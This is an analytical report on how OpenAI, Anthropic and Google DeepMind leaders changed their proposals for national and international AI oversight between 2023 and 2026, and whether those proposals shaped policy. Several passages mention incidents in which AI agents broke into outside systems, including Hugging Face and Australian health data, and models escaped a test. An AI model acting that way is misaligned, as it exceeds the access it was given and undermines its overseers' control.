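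The incident channel is still worth having. In the payoff table, a country that puts *r* at 1 will race whatever its rival does, but even that country gains from a warning that prevents an accidental war. However, the channel gives neither side a reason to slow down, and a government might not use it to report a failure that would reveal a secret ability.

The Cold War offers some guidance on what could follow. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals in June 1963. That August they signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from outside the other's territory. The treaty left out underground tests, largely because the two countries couldn't agree on inspections. An AI agreement could likewise start with very large training runs at sites already visible to satellites.

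### Which should come first

Many of the IAEA's checks depend on national authorities. A country under full inspection must keep its own accounts of nuclear material, and the agency then verifies them. The US had a national atomic authority a decade before the IAEA opened. AI inspectors would also need a national authority in each country that could order companies to keep records and admit inspectors. CAISI can't do this.

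The incident channel needs national law even sooner. The OpenAI agent got into Australia's health statistics in June 2026, three months before the prime minister disclosed it. US officials can't quickly warn China about an incident that no company has reported to them. The FRONTIER Act, though purely domestic, would make the international channel more useful by requiring reports within 72 hours.

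Delaying chip tracking makes an agreement harder to verify, because inspectors may later have to find every chip that was shipped untracked. The countries that make chips and chipmaking machines could start a shared register now, before any of them has a regulator for frontier models. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing technology supply chains, is planning a related system. Tanner and colleagues write that it would record the origin of semiconductor shipments, starting with a pilot at Panama's ports. The system is meant to speed up trade, and a treaty would need far more detailed records, but some of the work would overlap.

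If the technical methods for verification take years to develop, research on them has to start before there is a treaty. Most of that work would be useful even without one, because many of the same tools work for domestic regulation, as Scher and Thiergart point out. A meter that shows Chinese inspectors how an American data centre uses its chips could show an American regulator the same thing.

Requiring incident reports and a few weeks of testing would use up little of a six-month lead and would protect Americans even if China did nothing. Some people will object that if the US regulates first, it gives away what it could have traded for Chinese restraint. That objection is weak against these measures, though it is a serious one against a long pause.

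If a rule required a larger sacrifice, Congress could make it conditional on other countries joining. The Montreal Protocol could not take effect until at least 11 parties had joined, representing two thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it covered. A US law could likewise set a limit on training that applied only once China had accepted the same limit and let inspectors check compliance. That would suit a government that is willing to slow down only if others do too. The limit would have to start well below what hidden sites could manage by the time it took effect, so a law written around today's training runs of 10^26 operations might be out of date before China signed.

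## How AI company leaders changed their proposals, 2023 to 2026

Altman called for both a national and an international regulator within a week in May 2023, and OpenAI proposed both again within a week in June 2026. He did change his position on whether a developer should need a government's approval before it releases a model. He supported that requirement in 2023 and, two years later, called a version of it "disastrous". OpenAI's plan of June 2026 falls between those two positions, with a compulsory test that can't stop a launch.

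In the table, a reversal means that a leader gave up an earlier position. An addition means that the leader kept the earlier position and also proposed something new, such as an international body for a job that no national body can do. A change of emphasis means that the leader emphasized to a particular audience the part of the plan that concerned it most.

| Date | Statement | Level | Binding or voluntary | Change |
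| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 May 2023 | Altman asks the Senate for licensing | US first, then global | Binding | Starting point |
| 22 May 2023 | OpenAI proposes an authority like the IAEA | International | Binding, after voluntary first steps | Addition |
| 8 May 2025 | Altman rejects EU-style approval before release | National | Against a binding approval rule | Reversal |
| 19 February 2026 | Altman's speech in Delhi | International | Not specified | Emphasis |
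| 3 June 2026 | OpenAI's blueprint | National | Binding tests, no power to block | Partial reversal of 2025 |
| 8 June 2026 | Altman and Pachocki's memo | International | Not specified | Emphasis |
| 1 July 2026 | Altman's article on a forum | International, US-led | Access depends on following the rules | Emphasis |
| 2025 to early 2026 | Anthropic backs transparency laws | State and national | Binding, but only disclosure | Starting point |
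| 4 June 2026 | Anthropic wants an option to pause | International | Voluntary, if rivals also stop | Addition |
| 10 June 2026 | Amodei wants tests and a power to block | National | Binding | Addition |
| January 2026 | Hassabis would accept a pause if everyone joined | International | No body proposed | Starting point |
| 14 July 2026 | Hassabis's standards body | National, as a basis for international standards | Voluntary, later binding | Addition |

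### Two proposals in six days

Altman's opening statement to the Senate in 2023 was fairly tentative. According to Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023), he said the US government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the development and release of models above some threshold of capability. DW's *ChatGPT chief urges AI regulation in US Senate testimony* reported that he also told the senators the US should act first, "but to be effective we do need something global". PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) described the request as one for "a U.S. or global agency".

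Six days later, Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed an international authority in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They thought the world would "eventually need something like an IAEA" for efforts above a threshold of capability or computing power. The authority would inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict deployment. Companies could start by adopting parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then put it into law. A national licence therefore fits the plan as an intermediate stage, which is the main reason to call the second proposal an addition to the first.

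OpenAI's leaders also suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast frontier capability grows each year, and proposed tracking computation and energy use to make oversight workable. They gave no figure for the limit. According to Anthropic's more recent *When AI builds itself*, the length of task that models can reliably complete doubles about every four months, or eightfold in a year. At that rate, a developer whose model manages 12-hour tasks would have one that manages 96-hour tasks a year later. A cap of one doubling a year would hold it to 24 hours.

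They did not think the models of 2023 needed this regulation, because the risks seemed comparable to those of other internet technologies. They wanted companies and open-source projects below the threshold to operate without licences or audits. They also did not want to stop AI development, and wrote that preventing superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail.

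Altman repeated the comparison with the IAEA in Abu Dhabi in June 2023, according to The Star's *OpenAI CEO suggests international agency like UN's nuclear watchdog could oversee AI*. In July 2024 he wrote in the Washington Post about a contest between democratic and authoritarian AI. He still wanted new models for global governance, but GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* found a general undertone that Washington should trust the industry to regulate itself.

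### The 2025 hearing

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025 for a Commerce Committee hearing called "Winning the AI Race". He listed what the US needed to stay ahead, including "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". A senator then asked how harmful it would be if America followed the EU and created a "heavy-handed prior approval" process for AI. "I think that would be disastrous," Altman answered, according to Coconote's automatic transcript.

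The question was loaded, because few witnesses would defend anything described as heavy-handed, and the EU doesn't license general-purpose models. Someone could without contradiction oppose a broad, slow approval process and support a narrow licence for the few most capable models. Most news reports dropped the qualification. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025), for example, reported that he had called prior government approval disastrous.

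He had still reversed his position, though less completely than the headlines suggested. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for licences, which are a form of prior approval. Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) describes all four executives at the hearing, from OpenAI, Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave, as urging a hands-off approach.

### What OpenAI proposed in 2026

Altman told an international AI summit in Delhi on 19 February 2026 that the world "urgently" needed regulation, according to an AFP report in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper. He expected that the world "may need something like the IAEA" that could respond rapidly to changing circumstances. This was, if anything, a more cautious version of OpenAI's 2023 position that such a body would likely be necessary.

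He also warned in Delhi that centralising AI "in one company or country could lead to ruin". By July, he was arguing in the Financial Times that the United States should lead the forum. The two statements are compatible, because a country can lead a forum without controlling the technology. Each suits its audience, first a summit in India and then Washington, so the difference looks like a change of emphasis.

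OpenAI's blueprint of 3 June was written for Congress, so its proposals were national. It included a compulsory test, which is far more than Altman wanted in 2025, but it had no veto and so falls short of what he wanted in 2023.

On 8 June, five days after the blueprint, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, turned to the international level. *Built for broad benefit* (Altman and Pachocki, 2026) said OpenAI had "long believed" there should ultimately be an international organisation to coordinate leading AI efforts. The 2023 post supports this claim. Altman and Pachocki wanted the organisation to make coordinated action possible, including "slowing frontier development when needed". OpenAI had already suggested one way of slowing down, a yearly cap on capability.

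The same memo makes an automated AI researcher one of the company's three main goals. Altman and Pachocki think that by March 2028, AI systems working with OpenAI's staff may do a significant fraction of its research. This goal seems at odds with the memo's call for ways to slow AI development, since many people want those ways because AI research could accelerate itself. Altman and Pachocki answer that making AI safe is a hard research problem, and that people will need AI's help to solve it in time. They could be right, but OpenAI also has a commercial reason to automate its research.

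OpenAI has changed the powers of its proposed international body more than the level at which it would operate. The authority it proposed in 2023 would have inspected developers and restricted their models. The June 2026 memo describes an organisation that "helps coordinate". The forum Altman proposed in July would reward those who follow its rules, but he left open how the rules would be enforced, as SiliconANGLE pointed out. He may still want the stronger version, since a short memo or newspaper article needn't list every power, but he hasn't asked for it in any of these 2026 statements.

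### "Regulatory nihilism"

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI published a 13-page paper called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, with ideas such as public wealth funds and shorter workweeks. Altman compared it to the New Deal. Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, objected that changes this large would not happen without heavy political work. On that reading, he wrote, the paper was "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning that OpenAI was proposing reforms too big to happen while modest rules went unwritten.

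Goldman (2026), in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big*, reports several milder views of OpenAI's paper. Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser, had already heard most of its ideas in the Senate's AI forums in 2023 and 2024, and thought the means to carry them out were missing. Lucia Velasco, a former head of AI policy at a UN technology office, thought the paper deserved serious attention but wanted someone other than OpenAI to conclude the discussion. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group that had clashed with OpenAI, thought the paper was a real improvement on the company's vaguer earlier documents and liked its suggestions on auditing and incident reporting.

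Goldman reports no direct reply from OpenAI to Leicht. The closest thing to one is the company's introduction, which offered the ideas as "a starting point for discussion" and not as final recommendations. The June blueprint is a better answer to the charge of nihilism, because it asks Congress for audits, incident reports and compulsory tests.

Leicht's stronger point was that the industry should put its political money behind this kind of agenda. Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the largest donor to Leading the Future, a political committee that favours light rules for AI. The committee opposed Alex Bores, a congressional candidate in New York who wrote the state's AI safety law. The announcement of OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) cites that law as something for Congress to build on. Brockman's donations are not OpenAI's, but a legislator deciding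 how seriously to take the blueprint would probably consider them.

### Anthropic and the option to pause

Anthropic's national position became stricter, but its earlier position allowed for this, since Amodei describes the disclosure laws as a way to gather evidence for later rules. His 2026 plan keeps the disclosure and adds binding tests. In 2024, Anthropic had what Amodei calls "mixed feelings" about SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic AI risks, and he wrote two public letters about it. A critic could therefore call the 2026 plan a reversal, but having mixed feelings about one early bill does not mean that Anthropic opposed binding law in general.

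The proposal of 4 June was a new kind of proposal. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark, writing for Anthropic's research institute, began with evidence that AI was already speeding up AI development. Claude had written more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic added in May. On a standard test of making training code run faster, the average speedup achieved by AI had risen from about threefold to about 52-fold in a year. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Favaro and Clark admitted that some of their figures exaggerated the trend. For instance, engineers were producing eight times as much code as in 2024, but that figure almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity.

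They concluded from this that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development". They expected Anthropic to hold back too, provided that its closest rivals did the same and there were systems to verify it. Several well-resourced labs in several countries would have to agree, and someone would have to settle what triggers a pause, what ends it and who decides. A single company could pause immediately, but they thought this would mostly change which company was in the lead.

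Several accounts made Anthropic's position sound like a request to stop immediately. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) says Anthropic called on the major laboratories to decelerate or pause. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* reports that Anthropic thought "unilaterally" slowing down would be good. Favaro and Clark wrote nearly the opposite, warning that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it let the least cautious developers catch up.

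Six days later, Amodei published his plan for a US agency. The two proposals deal with different problems. A US agency could stop Anthropic from releasing a dangerous model, but it couldn't assure Anthropic that a laboratory in China had stopped training one.

### From Davos to a standards body

Hassabis and Amodei disagreed about AI timelines when they shared a stage in Davos on 20 January 2026. Amodei thought AI might match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027, while Hassabis gave human-level AI a 50 percent chance by the end of the decade, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *The Day After AGI* (2026). But Hassabis said a "slightly slower pace" might be good, so that society could get this right, and Amodei said he would prefer that too. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world's too busy to help* reports that when Hassabis was asked in another session whether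 he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined, he said, "I think so." Both men insisted that they couldn't slow down alone.

Hassabis's January answer was to a hypothetical question and named no institution. In July he proposed one, a US standards body, and asked for less agreement. His condition in January was that everybody join, which may never happen, but an American body could begin with the labs that want access to the American market. He told Axios that he wanted it running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). He still hopes for a wider agreement, and the plan adds a first step towards it.

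### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to "support an international effort" to build technical and governance tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wanted to be able to pause later, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, said "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

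Reports give different numbers of signatures because people kept signing. A copy of the list from the first day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), has 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. A day later there were 1,224, the figure most often quoted. The programmer Simon Willison put the total at 1,324 in early August.

Amodei signed, as did Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao. An early count, using staff numbers from LinkedIn, found that 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff had signed, compared with 3.3 percent of OpenAI's and 1.9 percent of Google DeepMind's. Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces that count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and notes that senior people signed at a much higher rate. The statement therefore shows that many research leaders wanted this option, but not what most employees thought, because those who didn't sign may have disagreed, been cautious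 or been too busy.

OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the employees' petition. Anthropic wrote that its own research pointed to the need for such tools. OpenAI was more guarded, saying that "at some point in the future" AI development might accelerate so much that the world would need to pace it, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording and that he had discussed the need for pacing with the White House, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Although the statement might look like an employees' revolt from outside, OpenAI's involvement makes it partly a company position.

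The statement asked for tools, so people who wanted different things could all sign it. Three of the signatories worked at OpenAI. Dean Ball thought the US and China would be enough to start with. Micah Carroll thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban. Geoff Penington expected trouble with antitrust law.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought the statement conceded too much to win this breadth of support. It opens by describing a much better future as "not guaranteed", although some experts put the chance of AI destroying civilisation above 90 percent and others at between 2 and 20 percent. He argued that if engineers disagreed like that about a bridge's safety, the authorities would close it at once. His criticism of the wording is fair, but a blunter text would probably have lost signatures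 from the people whose names brought it news coverage.

### Why they changed

New evidence explains Anthropic's move to binding tests better than it explains OpenAI's actions. Anthropic disclosed in April what Mythos Preview could do to computer security, and Amodei's essay followed two months later. The Hugging Face break-in had a similar effect on OpenAI's leaders, but it came too late to explain their June memo. Altman said it was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it had forced the company to pause training. By September, Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) had quoted Pachocki's view that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

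But evidence of risk can't explain why Altman moved away from government approval in 2025. Models were much more capable in May 2025 than in May 2023, and nobody had shown that they were safer.

Politics explains that better. At the 2023 hearing, the Democratic chairman regretted that Congress had failed to act on social media, and the senior Republican wondered whether AI would resemble the printing press or the atom bomb. By 2025 Republicans controlled the Senate and the White House, and that year's hearing was about how to beat China. Zvi's *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* quotes Wildeford, whose main guess at the time was that Altman was representing his business and trying to "fit in with the vibes". OpenAI's partial return in June 2026 also fits this explanation. The company published its blueprint one day after Trump signed an order on testing frontier models, and praised the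 order in the announcement.

Washington's political mood explains less about Anthropic's ideas, which went "far beyond anything currently under serious consideration" there, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Hassabis falls somewhere in between. He spent months briefing the administration, rival labs and European officials before he published his plan, and said the administration's response was very positive. He may have trimmed the plan to what officials would accept, or he may simply prefer proposals that have a chance of being adopted.

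The timing of the companies' share offerings lent support to the commercial explanation. Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially to sell shares, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before it asked for an option to pause. Semafor noted that OpenAI's filing coincided with its call for a possible slowdown. Warning that a product may soon be too powerful also advertises it, and rich companies can follow strict rules more easily. People suspected commercial motives long before the share offerings. In 2023 the ethicist Ravit Dotan said smaller companies feared that regulation might work only for the bigger ones, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Altman Wants International Body Akin To Nuclear Watchdog IAEA*.

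The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made a sharper version of the charge against Anthropic, which Willison (2026) reproduces. Howard argued that if the company with the best model really wanted to slow self-improving AI, it would stop using that model for frontier research and let everyone else have it. Instead, he said, Anthropic kept using the model for its own research and hindered others who tried to do the same. Anthropic could answer that giving everyone the model would spread its dangers and help rivals catch up, though restricting access also protects Anthropic's lead.

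Share offerings can't be the whole explanation. Altman's first calls came three years before OpenAI filed, and Hassabis works for Google, which has sold shares to the public since 2004. Investors may not like the message, either, because a promise to slow down is bad news for anyone buying a share of future growth. A promise that applies only once every serious rival has verifiably stopped is much less bad for them, because it may never take effect. Clark gave Axios a simpler reason for publishing, which was to "give people a sense of what's coming" (*Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors*, 2026). Companies about to sell shares must also disclose serious risks, so some overlap between warnings and filings was likely anyway.

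The last possibility is that these leaders meant what they said about both national and international agencies. For Altman, the best evidence is how often he proposed the two together. He backed a national licence and an international authority under a Democratic president, when OpenAI had no share offering to promote, and he was still calling for something like the IAEA in 2026 under a Republican president who dislikes global governance. If he had only been following political opinion in Washington, he would probably have dropped the international proposal. He did drop the licence, so his belief in an international body looks steadier than his belief in a regulator that could refuse him permission.

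We can't judge how sincere the company leaders are from their statements alone, because nearly everything they offered depends on somebody else acting first. A sacrifice that a company made on its own would be better evidence. The closest example is OpenAI's decision to pause some of its own training after the Hugging Face break-in, but its models had just escaped from a test, so it had good reasons to pause and investigate whatever it believed about treaties.

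## Whether these proposals moved policymakers

Officials can act on a proposal whether or not the person behind it is sincere. They can also reach the same idea themselves or get it from someone else, so a policy that resembles a company's plan is weak evidence that the company caused it. The evidence was especially weak in 2026. The heads of three leading companies had between them backed AI bodies modeled on the FAA, FINRA and the IAEA, so almost anything a government did about frontier models would have looked a little like one of those proposals.

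A stricter test of influence requires that an official adopt a specific feature after someone proposes it, credit the proposal, and have had no earlier plan to do the same thing. The feature has to be specific because so many people want "more testing" that no one can trace where an official got the idea, while the source of a 30-day limit on testing is easier to trace.

The test can miss real influence, because officials have little reason to announce that a company gave them an idea. It also misses any rule that officials quietly dropped because a company objected. The test can overstate influence too, because an agency may cite a comment without changing the rule. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023, in which about two thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with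 no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments that they rejected, which the study's author thinks helped them build a legal defence.

### The Senate framework of 2023

Senators Blumenthal and Hawley, who led the subcommittee that heard Altman ask for licensing, published a framework for an AI law on 8 September 2023, less than four months after his testimony. Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* reports that, under the framework, an independent oversight body would license companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models and could audit applicants.

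That is fairly close to what Altman wanted, and at least one of the sponsors, Hawley, seems to have changed his mind about an agency. At the hearing in May, he doubted that one would help, because regulated companies tend to capture their regulators, and he asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue AI companies. By September he had accepted the agency but still wanted people to be able to sue. Crowell & Moring's *Oversight of AI* describes a right for private citizens to sue over breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms.

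But the senators' one-page framework credited nobody, and they could have got the idea of an agency from several people. Marcus asked for one at the same hearing. Senator Michael Bennet had introduced a bill for a federal commission on digital platforms a year earlier. In June 2023 the executive director of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, told a House committee that the country might need a new body to license AI software.

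The industry's witnesses also disagreed. IBM's witness told the senators in May that a new agency was unnecessary, but the senators proposed one anyway. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analysed the subcommittee's six hearings on AI oversight, which had 21 witnesses and 15 hours of testimony. She concludes that the participants overwhelmingly represented the technology industry and used familiar stories about technology to make some kinds of regulation look infeasible or even anti-American. That may well have narrowed what senators were willing to consider later, but it explains less about the framework, because four of the six hearings took place after the framework was published and two of the three witnesses at the July hearing were academics.

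The May hearing probably influenced the framework, since a sceptical senator heard the case for an agency and then adopted it. Altman's influence is hard to separate from Marcus's, though a company head who asks for a licence probably makes the idea easier for a Republican to support.

The influence didn't last. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal by the end of 2023, but he and Hawley did not introduce their bill until September 2025, and it left out the licence. Altman had turned against prior approval by then, but so had much of Washington, and there is no public evidence that the senators weakened their plan because of him.

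### The FINRA-style plan

On 17 July 2026, three days after Hassabis published his plan for a standards body, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a very similar proposal for an independent regulator that would report to the SEC. *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), Claims Journal's reprint of the story, reports that Bessent had helped develop the proposal and that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, was reviewing it. Trump had not yet seen it.

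Three days is far too short for the essay to have caused this. Hassabis's private talks might have, because he had been briefing the administration for months and Google had already published the idea. Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, writes that Google adopted the FINRA structure in a June paper and called it a "FARO". Thomas had proposed a similar body in April. A year before that, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argued against a centralised government regulator, partly because companies might capture it. Bessent ran a hedge fund before he joined the government, so he would have known about FINRA without hearing of it from an AI company.

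Policymakers may also have influenced the proposals. In late April, White House officials told executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI about some of the oversight plans they were considering, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Weighs AI Working Group, Model Testing, NYT Reports* (2026). One possibility was a government review of new models. The companies could then write proposals they knew the White House might accept.

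Hassabis chose the same 30-day limit that Trump had set in his order of 2 June. That was well below the 90 days in the rejected draft but above the 14 that some industry officials wanted. Industry pressure may therefore have already shortened the limit by the time Hassabis adopted it. Of the specific features in these episodes, the limit moved most clearly in the industry's direction, towards less oversight.

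Bessent's choice of the SEC is harder to trace to the AI companies. Fortune (2026) explained that only the SEC has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to self-regulatory organisations. That can't be quite right, because Thomas, who would build the supervisor around CAISI, points out that Congress has used the same model for futures trading, the electricity grid and horse racing. Another reason for choosing a financial regulator, Claims Journal suggests, is that the plan was also for Wall Street firms, which feared AI-assisted cyberattacks and would help set the standards.

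Companies can also influence policy without publishing proposals. According to the same report, Anthropic and OpenAI had complained that the government's June restrictions were excessive, and officials wanted a more predictable system. But others opposed creating a regulator. When the Chinese company Moonshot released a strong rival to American models that week, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump on technology, blamed calls for government approval of models.

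The plan was then delayed. The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation. By 28 August, when Hess (2026) covered the delay in *US still pinning down AI approach*, the administration was also considering a ban on Chinese open models.

A month later, the companies signed the voluntary accord. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the signatories also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. Those meetings could grow into something like the body Hassabis proposed, but they have no independent majority and no federal supervisor. The accord includes outside evaluation, which all three company heads had asked for. The companies almost certainly influenced its text, because it needed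 their signatures. But the accord Amodei signed in September doesn't give the government the power to block models, which he had asked for in June.

### The US-led forum

Altman's proposed forum has had even less visible effect in Washington. After the G7 lunch on 17 June, Lehane told reporters that there had been "really a coalescing" of countries and companies around the idea, according to Semafor. Carney's comparison with the Financial Stability Board suggests that he took it seriously. Macron announced a platform for common standards the same day, but France was hosting the summit and had probably prepared much of the platform beforehand. By late October, G7 ministers were still treating an expert group as an option.

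The US government, which Altman wanted to lead the forum, warned the Security Council on 23 September against any drift toward global governance. That doesn't strictly rule out his proposal, since an administration could reject a UN authority and still want a forum that it leads. But six days later, Trump signed an accord with six American companies, and no other government took part.

The closest international result came in November. The US and eight partners agreed to identify and protect AI technologies and supply networks exposed to risks involving China, according to EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), which cites the Financial Times. The agreement looks more like the trade in chips and components that Amodei wanted than a forum on safety standards. It is poor evidence that he persuaded anyone, because the US had already launched Pax Silica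 in December 2025.

### The incidents as a rival cause

There is better evidence that policymakers responded to Anthropic's disclosure in April of what Mythos could do to computer security than to any of the company proposals. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, said officials were studying an order under which new models would be released once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) described the vetting system as a response to models like Mythos. Hassett spoke a month before Amodei published his plan for an FAA-style agency.

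The change is more striking because in March the administration had advised Congress against a new rulemaking body for AI. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the June order as a sharp break, even though the final version was voluntary and CAISI already tested some models by agreement.

Mythos helps explain why officials acted, but not which institution they chose. Five days after his comparison with drug approval, Hassett said nobody at the White House wanted a "giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs", according to The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026). Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded body would avoid creating one, so it may have helped officials who already wanted oversight but didn't want to build an agency. If so, the proposal influenced the form of the plan,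 but not the decision to have one.

The later incidents became public too late to explain the July plan. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in a few days after Bloomberg's report, and the Australian health-data breach became public only in September. Both could have affected the accord. Mascellino links the accord's promise to stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways to disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. That month a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic, over fears that AI could escape human control, had also caused an uproar, according to Digital Journal's *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026).

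| Possible cause | What officials did next | Did they credit it? | Did they have an earlier plan? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Altman's request for licensing, May 2023 | Two senators proposed licensing, but their later bill left it out | Not in the framework | Hawley had doubted that an agency would help |
| Hassabis's essay, July 2026 | Officials drafted an order, which stalled | No public credit | Yes, already under review |
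| Altman's forum, June 2026 | G7 ministers discussed an expert group; the US set up no forum | Carney discussed the idea | Unclear |
| Mythos, April 2026 | Trump ordered a voluntary system for access before release | Hassett linked his plan to such models | CAISI already had voluntary agreements |
| Break-ins disclosed from July to September 2026 | Six companies promised Trump to prevent unintended hacking | Not by name, but the wording fits | Companies had already made some of the promises |

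Events don't automatically lead to rules, either. The draft order for a regulator stalled in the weeks after the Hugging Face disclosure, which might have been expected to speed it up. Competition with China was pushing the administration away from regulation.

Incidents and company influence also overlap as causes. Anthropic built Mythos, tested it and decided what to disclose, so officials got much of their evidence from a company that was about to ask for regulation. Even if the capabilities were real, Anthropic could have presented them to officials in the way that suited it best. Outside tests would help officials distinguish the capabilities from the company's presentation of them, so even people who don't want a body like CAISI to license anything have a reason to want one.

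### Research on corporate influence

Most attempts to influence policy happen in private, so researchers have asked people who see them. For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues held 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They found the experts partly through staff and expert lists and partly through referrals, and excluded anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence, asked whether any were missing, and then asked which mattered most.

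| Channel | Interviews that identified it (of 17) |
| --- | --- |
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy, such as lobbying and private meetings | 13 |
| Influence through academics | 10 |
| Controlling what information officials get | 9 |
| The status of executives and technical experts | 7 |
| Influence through the media | 7 |

Wei and colleagues define regulatory capture as an outcome against the public interest that results from industry influence. By that definition, a company's influence on a good law is not capture. Most of the people they interviewed did not think US policy on general-purpose AI was captured, although many were worried about how much influence the industry had.

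Most of them worried that the industry would get weak rules or none, while only three discussed the usual complaint about licensing, that companies use policy to hold back competitors. One thought regulatory barriers made little difference when a single training run could cost a billion dollars. Another called industry consensus by far the biggest channel of influence, because governments often defer to it. That remark seems relevant to July 2026, when the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote that "everyone at the frontier of AI agrees" on third-party testing, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations*.

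The interviews give a good idea of where to look for influence, but they don't show that agenda-setting, which 15 of the 17 interviewees cited, changed any policy. Only two of the interviewees were current or former congressional staff, and the list of channels may have prompted some answers. The study was also done before company heads asked the Trump administration for a regulator.

Lobbying records cover more people but leave out what was said. According to figures cited by Wei and colleagues, the number of lobbyists working on AI in the US rose by 120 percent from 2022 to 2023, and industry hired 85 percent of those active in 2023. In its federal disclosures, OpenAI reported spending $260,000 on lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. The increase came after Altman asked for licences and before he rejected prior approval. The filings can't show whether OpenAI's lobbyists caused a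 change in Congress, responded to one, or spent most of their time on something else, such as energy.

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) looked at news coverage instead. It identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and found 249 cases of them in 100 articles about the EU's AI Act negotiations and three international AI summits between 2023 and 2025. One of the most common was the argument that regulation stifles innovation. The study helps show which tactics companies use, but it covers only what journalists reported, and a case that fits a pattern may not have changed any official's decision.

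Public comments on proposed rules leave a much better record. Tran and colleagues studied 2,664 comments on 40 federal requests and proposals about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society cited more research and law. This is not the pattern expected if companies were overwhelming officials with technical evidence, and Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone let the industry capture regulators. However, companies that can meet with a cabinet secretary may not need to put their best evidence in public comments, and the study did not test whether officials used the evidence in the comments.

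Dated drafts and meeting records would provide better evidence than any of these methods. If a draft of Bessent's plan from before Hassabis's first briefing already included a FINRA-style body, Hassabis did not give officials the idea. The case for his influence would be much stronger if the body first appeared in a draft a week after he met with officials, even if nobody in the White House ever credited him.

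## Whether these proposals moved news coverage and public opinion

Most voters learn about a company's proposal mainly through the news. Coverage can influence which issues they think about, an effect called agenda-setting. If break-ins by AI agents lead the news for a month, more people may name AI as a priority for Congress, even if nobody changes their mind about what Congress should do.

Coverage can also affect how people understand an issue, an effect researchers call framing. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press story about a poll, reported that "even leaders of the companies" building frontier AI were calling for a slowdown. The word "even" presents the call as an admission against the companies' own interests. A reporter who mentioned their planned share offerings instead could have made the same call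 look like advertising.

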